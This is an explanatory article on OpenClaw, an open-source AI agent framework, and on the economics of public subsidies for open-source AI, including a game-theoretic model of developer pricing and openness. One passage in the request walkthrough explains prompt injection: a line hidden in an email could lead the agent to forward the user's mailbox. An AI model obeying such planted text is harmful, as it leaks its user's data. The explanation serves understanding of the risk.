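# Open-source AI agent frameworks and the economics of subsidising open-source AI

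## What open-source agents and open-weight models are, and how they are paid for

Open-source artificial intelligence consists of models and programs that people outside the organisation that made them can download, run and change. Much of it is built on language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Companies, universities and volunteers have paid for most of this work and given the results away. Governments now pay for some of it too. The US National Science Foundation funds models released with their training data, and several Chinese city districts offer grants to firms that use OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model operate a person's computer and online accounts.

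The word "open" means different things for software and for language models. Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and pass on its code, and OpenClaw meets that definition. A language model fits it less easily. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which nobody wrote by hand and nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Publishing that file lets other people use the model but doesn't show them how the developer made it.

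### The layers of an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output. For example, an agent with access to a browser and a payment card can book a flight that a chatbot could only suggest.

OpenClaw is an agent framework, which is software that connects a language model to tools, memory and accounts so that it can carry out tasks. The user chooses a model from another developer, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To run a model at home, the user also needs an inference engine such as Ollama, which loads the weights and computes the replies. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the engine, which turns a prompt into text, from OpenClaw, which handles the planning, scheduling and tools. OpenClaw also keeps a memory outside the model, which can take in only a limited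 amount of text at a time.

Skills are add-ons to the framework that give an agent instructions and code for a particular task. According to *Skills*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, a skill is a folder with a text file that needs only a name, a description and some instructions in ordinary language. Users share skills through a public registry, ClawHub, which had more than 40,000 entries by April 2026, according to a case study of OpenClaw's design in *ASTELD* (2026). The documentation tells users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code, and security researchers' later findings support that warning.

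### One request, from message to reply

Suppose a user sends OpenClaw a message on Telegram, asking it to find the plumber's latest invoice and put the due date in a calendar. The message goes to the gateway, OpenClaw's central process, which runs on the user's own computer or on a rented server. According to *Agent loop*, another page of OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway then attaches the message to a session, the stored record of that conversation. It also puts the message in a queue, so that two requests in the same session cannot run at once and overwrite each other's work.

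OpenClaw then assembles one long prompt for the model. It starts with standing instructions and adds a list of the available skills, giving only each one's name, description and file location to keep the list short. It also includes the conversation so far and files with background on the user's work.

The model can only return text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. Instead it returns a tool call, which here names the mail search tool and gives the words to search for. OpenClaw checks that the call has the right form, runs any plugin that might block it, and then carries out the search with the permissions the user has granted. It adds the result, the plumber's email, to the conversation and calls the model again. This time the model returns a tool call to write the date into the calendar. The loop ends when the model returns text with no tool call, a stopping rule that *ClawMobile* (2026)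 describes in adapting the design to smartphones. The gateway sends that text to Telegram as the reply and saves the record.

In this example, the plumber's email went into the same prompt as the user's request. If the sender had hidden a line in it asking for the whole mailbox, the model might have returned a tool call that forwarded the mailbox. This kind of attack is usually called prompt injection. The attacker hides text in material that an agent reads, and the agent wrongly treats it as its user's instructions. Although the mistake arises in the model, the damage depends on what the framework has permission to do.

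A run can start without a message. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes a background process that starts at regular intervals, checks for work and can send email or run commands while its owner sleeps. By default, OpenClaw allows a single attempt by the model to last up to 48 hours.

OpenClaw is free, but a request like the plumber's usually costs money, because companies that host models charge by the token, a fragment of text about four characters long. Each turn of the loop sends the conversation again. If the first call carries P tokens and every tool result adds r more, then n calls send nP + rn(n − 1)/2 tokens in total. For example, if the first call carries 5,000 tokens and each result adds 1,000, ten calls send 95,000 tokens, nineteen times as many as the first call alone. These figures are illustrative, and in practice hosts often discount repeated text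 and OpenClaw shortens old history. Each skill also adds about 24 tokens to the prompt, plus its name and description, so fifty skills add at least 1,200 tokens to every call.

In economics, a complement is a product that people buy alongside another. OpenClaw's complements include model calls and the cloud servers on which many people run it. Companies can therefore earn a good deal of money from a free framework they did not write.

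### Degrees of openness

Models differ in how much their developers publish, and the differences decide what a user can do.

| | What the developer publishes | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Access to a service | Send prompts and receive replies, on the terms of the developer or a licensed host |
| Open-weight model | The trained parameters | Run the model privately, keep one version indefinitely, train it further on new data, choose between hosts |
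| Fully open model | The parameters, the training data and the training code | All of the above, and also examine what went into the model and repeat or alter its training |

Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the weights, data and code for its OLMo models. The licence matters at every level of openness. Some developers let people download their weights but restrict what large companies may do with them. Such models are open-weight but not open source as programmers use the term.

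The provider of a closed model can raise its price, withdraw a version that customers depend on, or cut a customer off. It can also watch for misuse and stop it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control over downloaded copies, because it cannot recall them. Much of the dispute over open release is therefore about marginal risk, the extra risk from releasing a model openly compared with what people could already do without it.

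The larger open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many users rent them from a hosting company. These users still depend on a service, though they can move to another host that offers the same model. Retraining a fully open model takes even more computing power, so few users will ever do it, and researchers probably benefit most from the published data and code.

An agent can also combine open and closed layers. OpenClaw running with Claude, for example, has an open-source framework, a closed model and any third-party skills the user has added. People who say "open-source agent" usually mean only the framework.

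### OpenClaw from weekend project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a play on Claude, and Anthropic complained about its trademark. Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced these names through the project's code history. Some accounts, including the United Nations University's, give Clawdbot as the first name, probably because the program became famous under it. It gained 60,000 stars in 72 hours on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and had about 247,000 by early March. Users star a project to bookmark it, so these counts measure attention better than use.

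In February Steinberger took a job at OpenAI. He wrote on his site, steipete.me, that OpenAI already sponsored OpenClaw and that he was working on turning it into a foundation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised continued support for OpenClaw as an open-source project inside that foundation (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Volunteers ran it in the meantime, and *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) described them trying to keep up with the demands of a fast-changing kind of product.

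The OpenClaw Foundation followed in July 2026, as a US non-profit with a paid staff of ten. OpenClaw said in the launch announcement that the foundation's purpose was to keep the program independent and under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the copyright notice stays in place. Red Hat, which sells software and support built on open-source projects, joined as a founding member and explained that the move was a response to the worry that a single corporate backer might switch to a more restrictive licence or keep new features for paying customers. The MIT licence already gives some protection against this, because a new owner could change the terms for future versions, but anyone could continue developing the last free one.

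It is unclear how independent the foundation is in practice. Steinberger works for OpenAI, one of the foundation's major donors, and still makes the technical decisions. Other companies have some influence too, because they pay people to work on the code.

OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, turned a mainly personal tool into one for teams, with shared sessions, permissions based on a user's role, and stronger sandboxing (running actions in a closed-off part of the computer). A month later the project announced OpenClaw Enterprise, a separate, pre-1.0 platform for managing agents in sensitive workplaces. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), an October release of the main program, added full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

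It is hard to tell how many people use these agents. At its launch the foundation put the number of new "claws" at 4.5 million a week, but it didn't define a claw, and one person can presumably set up many. At the end of August, Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, found that public enthusiasm had cooled substantially since its peak in March. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on the project's own blog, wrote that deployment of such agents remained limited and that most organisations' IT departments banned them by default. Lin was introducing a product meant to solve that problem, but the admission is still unflattering to the project. Most likely, a great many people have tried OpenClaw and far fewer organisations rely on it.

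### Who pays for free software

Volunteers wrote much of OpenClaw, and thousands of people made their first contribution to any software project there. Employers now pay for a growing part of the work. Red Hat employs one of the core maintainers, who review and accept changes to the code. The Chinese technology company Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers to security, stability and ClawHub. OpenAI has set up an internal team, led by Steinberger, to work on what the foundation calls "shared product improvements".

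Sponsors give money or services directly to the foundation. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan, a public university, so some of the support may already come indirectly from public funds. Cloudflare, Vercel, Convex and GitHub provide infrastructure, and Blacksmith lends machines for testing. The foundation published no amounts, so outsiders cannot work out each donor's share of the cost.

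Several of these companies also sell products that people use alongside the free framework, which explains a good part of their support for it. Red Hat sells a platform on which businesses can run agents, and it wrote that its work on OpenClaw would feed directly into its products. NVIDIA makes the chips that run most AI models and offers a package that installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's own open models. OpenAI sells model calls. Each company gains when more people use the framework, but it has most reason to pay for the parts that help its own sales. No company has as strong a reason to pay for routine maintenance that helps everyone a little.

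The foundation told its donors that they were funding a public good. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people cannot easily be stopped from using. OpenClaw's code and weights published under a permissive licence both fit this definition. The computing power that runs them does not, because a chip busy with one person's request is not available for another's.

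Models are harder to fund in these ways than frameworks are. Steinberger could start OpenClaw as a weekend project, but few volunteers have the computing budget to train a large model before there is anything to release. Open-weight models therefore come mostly from companies that can earn the money back from other parts of their business, and a laboratory that wants to publish everything needs outside funding.

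### The forms public money takes

A government can be that patron in several ways. The simplest is a grant, in which an agency pays for specified work and does not ask for the money back. A public computing centre can instead give away computing time, which suits model developers because computing is often their largest expense. A government can also support customers by giving firms vouchers that they can spend only on approved purchases, such as cloud hosting or model calls.

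With equity, a public fund buys a share of a company and recovers some money if the company does well. If the fund pays what a private investor would pay, the purchase contains no subsidy. With a prize, the government pays only after someone achieves a stated result, so the entrants bear the risk of failure. Procurement is ordinary government buying. It becomes a subsidy when an agency pays more than the market price, or orders software partly to keep its maker in business.

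These forms can subsidise either production or adoption. A production subsidy is public money for making or maintaining software or models, such as the US National Science Foundation's support for the Allen Institute's fully open models. Anyone can download those models, including people who pay no US tax. An adoption subsidy is public money for installing, using or building a business on software or models, such as the Chinese district grants for firms that use OpenClaw. Free computing time is a production subsidy when a laboratory uses it to train a model and an adoption subsidy when a shop uses it to run its customer service.

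OpenClaw has no purchase price, so a subsidy for adopting it pays for staff, servers and model calls. None of the money has to reach the people who maintain the code.

Judging such a programme requires knowing its additionality and its incidence. Additionality is the part of the funded activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. If a firm was going to install OpenClaw anyway, a grant for doing so gives the firm money but leads to no extra activity. Incidence describes who ends up with the benefit after prices and terms have adjusted. Suppose a district gives a firm a voucher worth 1,000 yuan towards hosting, and the hosting company then raises its price by 300 yuan. The firm gains 700 yuan and the host gains 300, although the district's accounts show the whole sum going to the firm.

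## Economic theory: why markets underfund open-source AI and when a subsidy helps

Economists have long argued that public goods, such as OpenClaw's code, receive too little funding. Everyone who uses a free program benefits from its upkeep, whether or not they pay for it. Each user therefore has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free-riding.

### A worked example

Suppose ten firms use the same agent framework. A year of maintenance costs 100 and would save each firm 30 by preventing breakdowns and security problems. The firms would save 300 in total, so the work is well worth doing. But a firm that paid for it alone would lose 70, so no firm does.

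As few as four firms could share the cost, since each would pay 25 and gain 30. The other six would then gain 30 without paying, so every firm would rather be one of the six, and the ten may well end up with no maintenance. More users don't necessarily help. Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, describe a model by Johnson in which the chance that anybody writes a useful program need not rise with the number of people who could write it, because each of them has more people who might write it instead.

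Now suppose the government pays the 100. Taxes cost society more than the money they raise, because some people work or invest less when they are taxed. If that extra cost is 30 for every 100 spent, the maintenance costs 130 in all and brings 300 in benefits, a net gain of 170.

The result changes if one firm would have paid anyway. Suppose one of the ten also sells cloud servers, and a better framework would bring it another 90 in profit. Its total gain would be 120, so it would pay the 100 itself. A government grant would then buy no extra maintenance. It would move 100 from taxpayers to the server company, and society would lose the 30 it cost to raise the tax.

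A government usually can't tell which of these situations it is in. Let *a* be the chance that the work would not happen without the grant, B the total gain from the work, C its cost, and *t* the extra cost of raising each unit of tax. The expected net gain from the grant is

a(B − C) − tC

With the first set of numbers, this is 200*a* − 30, which is positive whenever *a* is above 15%. So a grant can be good value even when the work would probably have happened without it. Additionality matters most when the work is only just worth its cost. If each firm gained only 14, the formula would give 40*a* − 30, and *a* would have to exceed 75%.

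Governments can free-ride on each other just as firms do. If only four of the ten firms are in the country that pays, that country gains 120 at a cost of 130, so its government does better to wait for another government to act.

### Why firms pay without a subsidy

A good deal of open-source software exists without public money, so free-riding does not always prevent people from writing it. Some people write code because they need it. The Apache web server began when Brian Behlendorf, who ran the website of *Wired* magazine, and six other developers started collecting their fixes to an older program. Others want a reputation, and open code lets employers see who wrote what. *The Economics of Technology Sharing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) reports a study by Hann and colleagues of 147 Apache contributors. Those who reached a high rank in the project earned 14 to 29% more, while the number of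 contributions made little difference to pay. The study tracked the same people over time, so the result does not just reflect better-paid programmers rising higher.

Programmers earn a reputation mostly for work that other programmers notice, and few notice documentation or technical support. The founders of the Perl Institute wanted to get this dull work done for the Perl programming language, but the institute failed, though Lerner and Tirole thought personalities might have been to blame. Much of the upkeep of an agent framework is similarly dull, and free-riding is probably worst on that work.

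Companies can also profit from open source by selling complementary products or services. IBM reportedly spent more than $1 billion on open-source projects in 2001, and it sold consulting services alongside them. Lerner and Tirole compare this to giving away the razor to sell more blades. A company gains from releasing a product when the extra profit on complements exceeds the profit it gives up on the product itself. A company that trails the market leader has little profit to give up, which may explain why Netscape released part of its browser code in 1998. Similarly, a developer whose AI model sells poorly loses little by releasing it as an open-weight model, and may gain customers for its cloud service.

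Releasing or supporting free software can also hurt a rival. Lerner and Tirole (2000) suggested that the computer maker Sun might benefit from anything that weakened Microsoft. They also reasoned that Intel would earn more if the free operating system Linux replaced Windows on personal computers, because chips and operating systems are complements.

Even so, they expected company support to stay limited unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium to share the costs. The OpenClaw Foundation is roughly such a consortium, so free-riding there is probably less severe than in the ten-firm example.

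### The case against public support

In *Public Subsidies for Open Source* (2003), Schmidt and Schnitzer argued that software markets can fail because programs are expensive to write and almost free to copy, innovation matters a great deal, and customers find it hard to leave a product that everyone else uses. They concluded that open source would solve these problems in some settings but far from all. According to Lerner and Tirole's 2004 review, they accepted that free software benefits almost anyone who wants to use it today. But it leaves developers with little profit. Schmidt and Schnitzer thought that reputation and personal need would lead developers to fix bugs but rarely to make major breakthroughs, so a subsidy could lead to too much open source and too few new products.

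Saint-Paul's 2003 model, described in the same review, gives a more pessimistic result. In the model, companies and philanthropists both invent things. The inventions that philanthropists give away add to growth directly, but they also reduce companies' profits and therefore their research. Growth falls overall unless the companies are quite profitable. The division between companies and philanthropists fits AI badly, because companies develop most of the leading open-weight models and do so for commercial reasons. But the concern about lost profits still applies to closed developers.

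Another objection is that governments choose badly. CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, warned in *Competition, innovation and intellectual property rights in software markets* that officials may misjudge a project's long-term prospects and that suppliers will lobby for public contracts. It also cited Schmidt and Schnitzer's point that the wrong choice can do lasting damage in software. Public backing can push a whole market towards an inferior product if products become more useful as more people use them. Evans and Reddy (2003) called government preferences for open-source software "a solution in search of a problem" in *Government Preferences for Promoting Open-Source Software*.

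The VoxEU column *Should governments promote open source software* argues that markets may already contain too many open-source firms. Firms that share all their code cannot gain an advantage over each other by writing more of it, so they write less, much as a cartel holds back output. The column puts the best share of open-source firms at roughly 15 to 20% and suggests taxing open-source firms to help closed ones. This argument applies somewhat to a shared framework such as OpenClaw, but much less to open-weight models, because their developers train separate models and compete to make the best one.

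A subsidy can also crowd out private spending, which means that public money replaces money firms would have spent. A firm pays for improvements until the next one is no longer worth its cost to that firm. If the government has already paid for the first few, the firm can stop sooner. In the extreme case, like that of the server company in the example, the firm stops paying altogether.

### The replies

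The prediction that public funding crowds out private investment depends on the assumptions. *Crowding-in of complementary contributions to public goods* (Reisinger, Ressner and colleagues, 2014) models firms that compete in a commercial market and also invest in open-source software that complements their products. In this model, a government contribution can lead every firm to invest more. Roughly, a better free program attracts more customers, which makes each further improvement worth more to the firms. The result requires that doing two pieces of work together costs more than doing them separately, for instance because programmers get in each other's way. Whether that holds for AI is an empirical question, but companies that sell model calls and servers resemble the firms in the paper.

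To address the problem of bad choices, the VoxEU column proposes matching grants, which a government pays only if companies put in their own money. In the ten-firm example, if the government offers 50 on condition that the firms raise the other 50, two firms can pay 25 each and still gain, whereas four were needed before. The extra tax cost also falls from 30 to 15. A match shows that somebody values the work enough to spend money on it, but not that they would have refused to pay the full price, so the server company would accept the grant too.

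CPB argued that a free rival's effect on commercial incentives depends on how much competition already exists. It may give a seller with captive customers a reason to improve its product, but where competition is fierce, it may remove the profits that pay for research. Several developers already compete to sell language models, and an OpenClaw user can switch between them, so customer lock-in is a weak reason to fund another model. Lock-in may be a better reason to fund open agent frameworks, because an agent gathers memory, skills and account connections that its owner would not want to rebuild elsewhere.

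A more recent reply, in Nagle's *Strengthening digital infrastructure* (2024), points to growing evidence of high returns to investment in open source. High returns make B large, so the formula favours a grant even when additionality is low. But the average return on past work is a weak guide to the return on the next grant, which may pay for something much less useful.

### What production and adoption subsidies correct

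A production subsidy deals with free-riding directly, because it pays for work that no user wants to pay for alone. An adoption subsidy needs a different justification, since users can already copy the software for free.

People may not know that an open-source program exists, because its makers have little incentive to advertise it. *Government Policies Supporting Open Source Software for the Mass Market* (Comino and Manenti, 2005) models a market in which some consumers have never heard of open-source software. In the model, telling people about the software could make society better off, and so could requiring public agencies and schools to use it, but paying people to adopt it always made society worse off.

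Suppose, for example, that a closed program sells for 20 and costs nothing to copy. Someone who values it 15 more than a free alternative will still choose the free one to save 20. This is a small waste, because giving them the program they prefer would have cost nothing. Paying people 10 to adopt the free program increases the waste, because it also draws in people who value the closed one by up to 30 more. The waste is smaller with AI, because every model call uses computing power and part of the price covers that cost. Closed developers can also change their prices in response to a subsidy, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

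A better reason to subsidise OpenClaw is that firms learn from each other's attempts to use it. The first accountancy firm to let an agent handle invoices will make mistakes that the second can avoid, but the first has no reason to count that benefit when it decides whether to try. A grant can compensate the first firm for that benefit. The lessons have to reach other firms, so a government could reasonably require grant-holders to publish what went wrong. Lack of awareness is a poor reason for a subsidy, because OpenClaw had become one of the best-known programs on GitHub by the spring of 2026.

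CPB gave the related reason that some products become more useful as others adopt them. Each new user ignores this benefit to everyone else, so too few people may adopt. A large government customer can then help a free product reach a useful size. Economists disagree about this. An article on Joinup (2013), a European Commission site for public-sector software, warned that purchasing preferences for open source could reduce welfare, but it didn't extend the warning to code that governments provide themselves. The disagreement comes largely from what each model leaves out. Comino and Manenti focused on uninformed customers, while the research behind the Joinup article focused on the number of open-source firms.

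Adoption subsidies can also increase the loss from free-riding. If grants bring ten more firms to the framework in the example, maintenance becomes worth 600 in total but still only 30 to each firm, so no firm will pay for it. A government that subsidises adoption therefore has a stronger reason to subsidise maintenance as well.

### Does a theory of volunteer code fit a training run?

Early work on open source tried to explain why programmers contributed unpaid in their spare time. By 2007, according to the VoxEU column, most of the growth in open source came from companies that shared code to sell something else. Later models, which treat such companies as the main contributors, fit open-weight AI much better than the early work does.

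The total cost still matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that training a model costs 10 million and the published weights would be worth 3,000 to each of 10,000 firms. The total gain is three times the cost, as in the first example. But four firms could have paid for the maintenance in that example, whereas it would take 3,334 to pay for the training run without any of them losing money, and nobody is likely to organise that many. The free-riding argument therefore applies more strongly to training than to code, unless a company with a large complementary business pays for the run.

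Lerner and Tirole thought that an open-source project depended on dividing the work into pieces that people could do separately. This explanation of how volunteers get things done applies less well to training AI models, because a training run is hard to split among people working in their spare time. Test questions, datasets and tools are easier to divide, and volunteers do produce them.

CPB concluded that closed licences suit software with costly inputs other than programming, such as the graphic design in a video game, because the developer has to earn the money back. Computing power is that kind of input, but CPB's reasoning favours closed AI models only where developers must recover their costs from users. If a government pays for the training, they don't need to, and the choice is between two imperfect ways of raising the money. A closed model's price keeps some people from using it,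 while public funding requires taxes that discourage some work, and it leaves officials to decide what to train.

Models also become outdated faster than most software. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) points out that the theory of public goods mainly covers goods with stable properties, whereas language models improve rapidly. Published weights keep working, but they lose much of their value once better ones appear. A government that wants a competitive open model will have to pay for a series of them, and should count the cost of the whole series as C.

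### The case for public AI infrastructure

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, argue that paying for training is not enough. Model weights are useful only once someone runs them on expensive chips, adapts them and builds a usable service around them. Companies control most of these steps, and a company such as Meta can stop releasing models or tighten its licence at any time. They therefore call for public money to run models as well as train them, and for publicly accountable institutions to host them. One of their existing examples is the US National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers study the internal workings of open-weight models without owning the hardware.

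However, computing power is not a public good, as the paper partly concedes by calling AI models "impure public goods". A host can easily refuse people who don't pay, so free-riding doesn't explain why the market would provide too little computing power. There may still be good reasons to subsidise it, such as helping people who can't afford it or supporting research that benefits others, but these are reasons to subsidise particular users rather than make computing cheap for everyone.

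Tan and colleagues argue that commercial hosts can withdraw or change their terms, in reply to critics who think commercial hosting already works. This is a fair worry about any one host, but it is less serious for a model with a permanent, permissive licence, since users can switch hosts. Tan and colleagues also admit that Meta and other companies would benefit if the public paid to run open models. This raises the question of who ultimately gains from the subsidy (its incidence), since a cheap public service could mainly raise the profits of firms that build applications on it.

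The paper reports that, as of late May 2025, one of Meta's Llama models had about 6 million monthly downloads and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2-7B had about 29,000. It treats this gap as a sign that open development needs public support to last. The gap could also mean that most people preferred Llama or had simply heard of it, and public hosting wouldn't do much to change a preference for Llama. The paper cites GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope to counter the objection that governments run technology projects badly. These are selected successes, and none of them had to compete with several well-funded commercial rivals from the start.

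The argument is stronger for data. Companies improve their models by studying what users ask and how they rate the answers. With open models, this information is scattered among many hosts that don't share it. A public service could collect it with users' consent and publish what privacy allows. Any number of developers could then use the same records, so this part of the proposal would create a public good.

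### What theory cannot settle

Economic theory can show which quantities matter, but not how large they are. Nobody can work out from a model how likely Red Hat or NVIDIA would be to pay for a piece of maintenance without a grant, or how much research a closed developer would cancel if a free rival took some of its customers. Even whether a subsidy raises or lowers private spending depends on the cost of programming work, as Reisinger and colleagues found. Estimates of what existing open-source software is worth aren't enough either, because a government deciding on a grant needs to know the value of the extra work it would buy.

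These models also mostly leave out harm. They treat free programs as varying only in how useful they are, but an agent with access to someone's mailbox can do damage. B in the formula would have to be the gain minus the expected harm. An adoption subsidy for a framework with security flaws increases both, so B could be negative.

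## Economic theory: how companies change prices and openness when governments subsidise AI use

When a government subsidises AI use, it lowers customers' bills, but the company charging them may respond by raising its price, as the hosting company did in the earlier voucher example. A developer of AI models can also publish more or less about them, which affects how easily customers can adapt its models or switch to a rival. How the subsidy's benefit is split between customers and companies depends on both responses.

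*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the two responses together in a two-period game. The first version concluded that a developer could capture a subsidy entirely. The November 2026 revision makes the narrower claim that, under certain conditions, a subsidy can leave customers worse off than no subsidy.

### The players and their costs

The game has one established developer, which sells access to its AI model, and one customer, which builds an application on that model. In the second period, a rival developer appears and the customer chooses between the two. The paper's main real-world example of such a developer is Alibaba, which publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges to run them on its cloud service.

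In the first period the developer chooses a fee w₁ per unit of use, either high or low, and a level of openness η₁ between zero and a maximum η̄. Openness here covers anything that makes the AI model easier to adapt, such as published weights, documentation, tools and a permissive licence.

The customer then decides how much adaptation to do, Q₁. This is the work of testing the AI model, adjusting it and fitting it into the application. Xu and colleagues choose their units so that Q₁ also measures how good the application is and how much people use it. If the customer earns θ per unit of use, its first-period profit is

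(θ − w₁)Q₁ − cQ₁²/(1 + η₁)

where c sets the general cost of adaptation. Because Q₁ is squared, each improvement costs more than the last. Profit is highest at Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁)/2c, so the customer adapts more when the fee is lower or the AI model is more open.

In the second period both developers choose full openness, since there is no later rival who could benefit from it, and both charge the low fee. The customer's two options then differ only in what it can carry over from the first period:

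- Staying with the first developer costs cQ₂²/[(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η̄)].
- Switching to the rival costs cQ₂²/[(1 + η₁)(1 + η̄)].

The term kQ₁ stands for experience. A company that has used one AI model heavily knows where the model fails and has built tests and instructions around it. The parameter k measures how much this experience reduces the cost of further work. The cost of switching also depends on the first developer's openness, η₁, because customers can reuse published tools and designs with a rival's model. For example, DeepSeek built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the same adaptation software works with both models.

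The customer therefore stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

A customer stays with its current developer if its experience there saves it at least as much as the public knowledge it could take to the rival. Xu and colleagues call this learning-based lock-in. The developer charges no exit fee, but a customer that leaves can no longer use what it has learned.

They also describe k as the strength of a "data flywheel". In the game, only the customer learns and the AI model stays the same. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* instead uses the term for the process by which a developer learns from its customers and improves its next AI model.

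### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

Openness brings the developer more use and therefore more fee income, but too much of it loses the customer. A developer that wants to keep the customer should choose the highest openness that still meets the condition. Setting η₁ equal to kQ₁ and putting in the customer's best choice of Q₁ gives this limit:

η₁ = k(θ − w₁)/[2c − k(θ − w₁)]

A lower fee raises the limit, because more use gives the customer more experience. Three strategies are then worth considering:

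- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, open fully, and lose the customer in the second period.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee and keep the customer by limiting openness.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee and keep the customer, which allows more openness than Defend.

When k is low, experience matters little and the developer would have to publish almost nothing to keep the customer, so Harvest is the most profitable strategy. At a somewhat higher k, the second-period income becomes worth protecting, so the developer switches to Defend and its openness drops sharply. At a still higher k, a low fee builds up so much experience that Dominate is the most profitable, and openness rises again. Not all parameter values produce all three strategies, but when all three occur, openness is lowest in the middle range of k.

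### What a subsidy changes

If the government pays the customer s for each unit of use, the customer's net fee falls from w₁ to w₁ − s. If nothing else changed, the customer would adapt more and earn more. But the subsidy can also change which strategy is most profitable for the developer.

The paper's Proposition 4 finds that a subsidy below a certain size makes the developer switch strategy in two ranges of k. In the lower range, it moves from Defend to Harvest, and the two developers, the customer and the application's users all gain. In the upper range, it moves from Dominate to Defend and earns more, but adaptation falls in both periods, and the customer and users end up worse off than without the subsidy.

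The table below gives numerical examples of these switches. The figures are new calculations from Xu and colleagues' formulas and do not appear in their paper. They use the parameter values from the paper's subsidy charts: θ = 5, c = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.8, a maximum openness of 1.5 and a subsidy of 0.5. The units are arbitrary, and profits cover both periods.

| k | Subsidy | Strategy | Net fee, period 1 | Openness, period 1 | Adaptation, period 1 | Adaptation, period 2 | Developer's profit | Customer's profit |
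|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | None | Defend | 2.5 | 0.08 | 1.35 | 5.66 | 7.90 | 13.57 |
| 0.058 | 0.5 | Harvest | 2.0 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 14.69 | 9.38 | 40.14 |
| 0.120 | None | Defend | 2.5 | 0.18 | 1.47 | 6.18 | 8.62 | 14.81 |
| 0.120 | 0.5 | Defend | 2.0 | 0.22 | 1.83 | 7.16 | 10.30 | 19.58 |
| 0.184 | None | Dominate | 0.8 | 0.63 | 3.42 | 8.56 | 9.58 | 25.15 |
| 0.184 | 0.5 | Defend | 2.0 | 0.38 | 2.07 | 8.11 | 11.67 | 22.18 |

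In the harmful case, where k = 0.184, the developer raises its first-period fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so even after the subsidy the customer pays 2.0, two and a half times as much as before. Openness falls, and first-period adaptation drops by about 40%. In the second period the customer pays only 0.3 per unit, but it still adapts less than it would have without the subsidy because it has gained so much less experience. The government spends about 5.1, the developer gains 2.1 and the customer loses 3.0.

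The developer switches from Dominate to Defend because the subsidy brings extra use, and each extra unit in the first period earns it 2.5 under Defend but only 0.8 under Dominate. Without the subsidy, the developer earns 9.58 under Dominate and 9.51 under Defend. With the subsidy, it earns 11.67 under Defend, which is 0.08 more than the 11.59 it would earn under Dominate. The customer would have earned about 34 if the fee had stayed low.

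In this example, a government could prevent the harm by paying the subsidy only while the first-period fee stays at 0.8. The developer would give up very little, and its openness would rise to 0.76. Xu and colleagues warn, however, that limiting only the fee might lead a developer to reduce openness instead, and they leave the design of such conditions to later work. Under their formulas, a developer with a fixed fee has no reason to do this, but a real developer could save money by cutting something officials rarely check, such as documentation.

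At k = 0.058, the subsidy does much more good than its size would suggest, because the developer stops trying to keep the customer and opens fully. The customer's profit almost triples. Most of the benefit comes from the openness rather than the money. First-period adaptation is 1.35 under Defend, would reach 3.13 if the developer opened fully without a subsidy, and reaches 3.75 with the subsidy.

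The case of k = 0.12 is more typical. The developer keeps the same strategy and fee. The customer gains 4.8, and the developer gains 1.7 from the extra use. The subsidy costs the government 4.5.

### How much weight the subsidy result can bear

Both switching ranges are narrow. With these numbers, the comparison holds for k up to about 0.255. The helpful switch happens between roughly 0.050 and 0.066, and the harmful one between 0.180 and 0.187, so together they cover about 9% of the possible values. Nobody has measured k for a real company, so how often a real subsidy would fall into either range is unknown.

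The paper's measure of social welfare adds companies' profits to users' benefits but leaves out government spending. Including that spending would make the harmful case look worse. In the helpful case at k = 0.058, the gains are still much larger than the subsidy's cost of 9.2, though Proposition 4 does not guarantee this for other values.

The same formulas can also give the opposite switches when the low fee is 0.5, the value the paper uses for most of its other charts, instead of 0.8. Proposition 4 then no longer covers a subsidy of any size. At k = 0.185, for example, a subsidy of 0.5 moves the developer from Harvest to Defend. Its openness falls from 1.5 to 0.38, and the customer's profit falls from about 35.5 to 24.7. Here the harm comes from the developer protecting a customer it would otherwise have let go. So the paper gives good reason to watch for changes in strategy, but doesn't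 reliably predict which change will occur.

The restriction to two fees also matters, because the developer must either leave its fee alone or raise it by a large amount. If it could choose any fee and cared only about the current period, it would maximise w(θ + s − w) by setting a fee of (θ + s)/2. Each extra unit of subsidy would then raise the fee by half a unit, so the developer and the customer would share the subsidy equally. This gradual sharing is probably a more common problem than the sudden reversal at k = 0.184.

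Sellers in other markets respond to subsidies. Xu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Collinson and Ganong, who found that a general increase in the value of US housing vouchers raised rents but did little to improve the quality of the homes. This supports the general concern that sellers capture part of a subsidy, but it is not evidence that AI developers would reduce openness.

### When compulsory openness backfires

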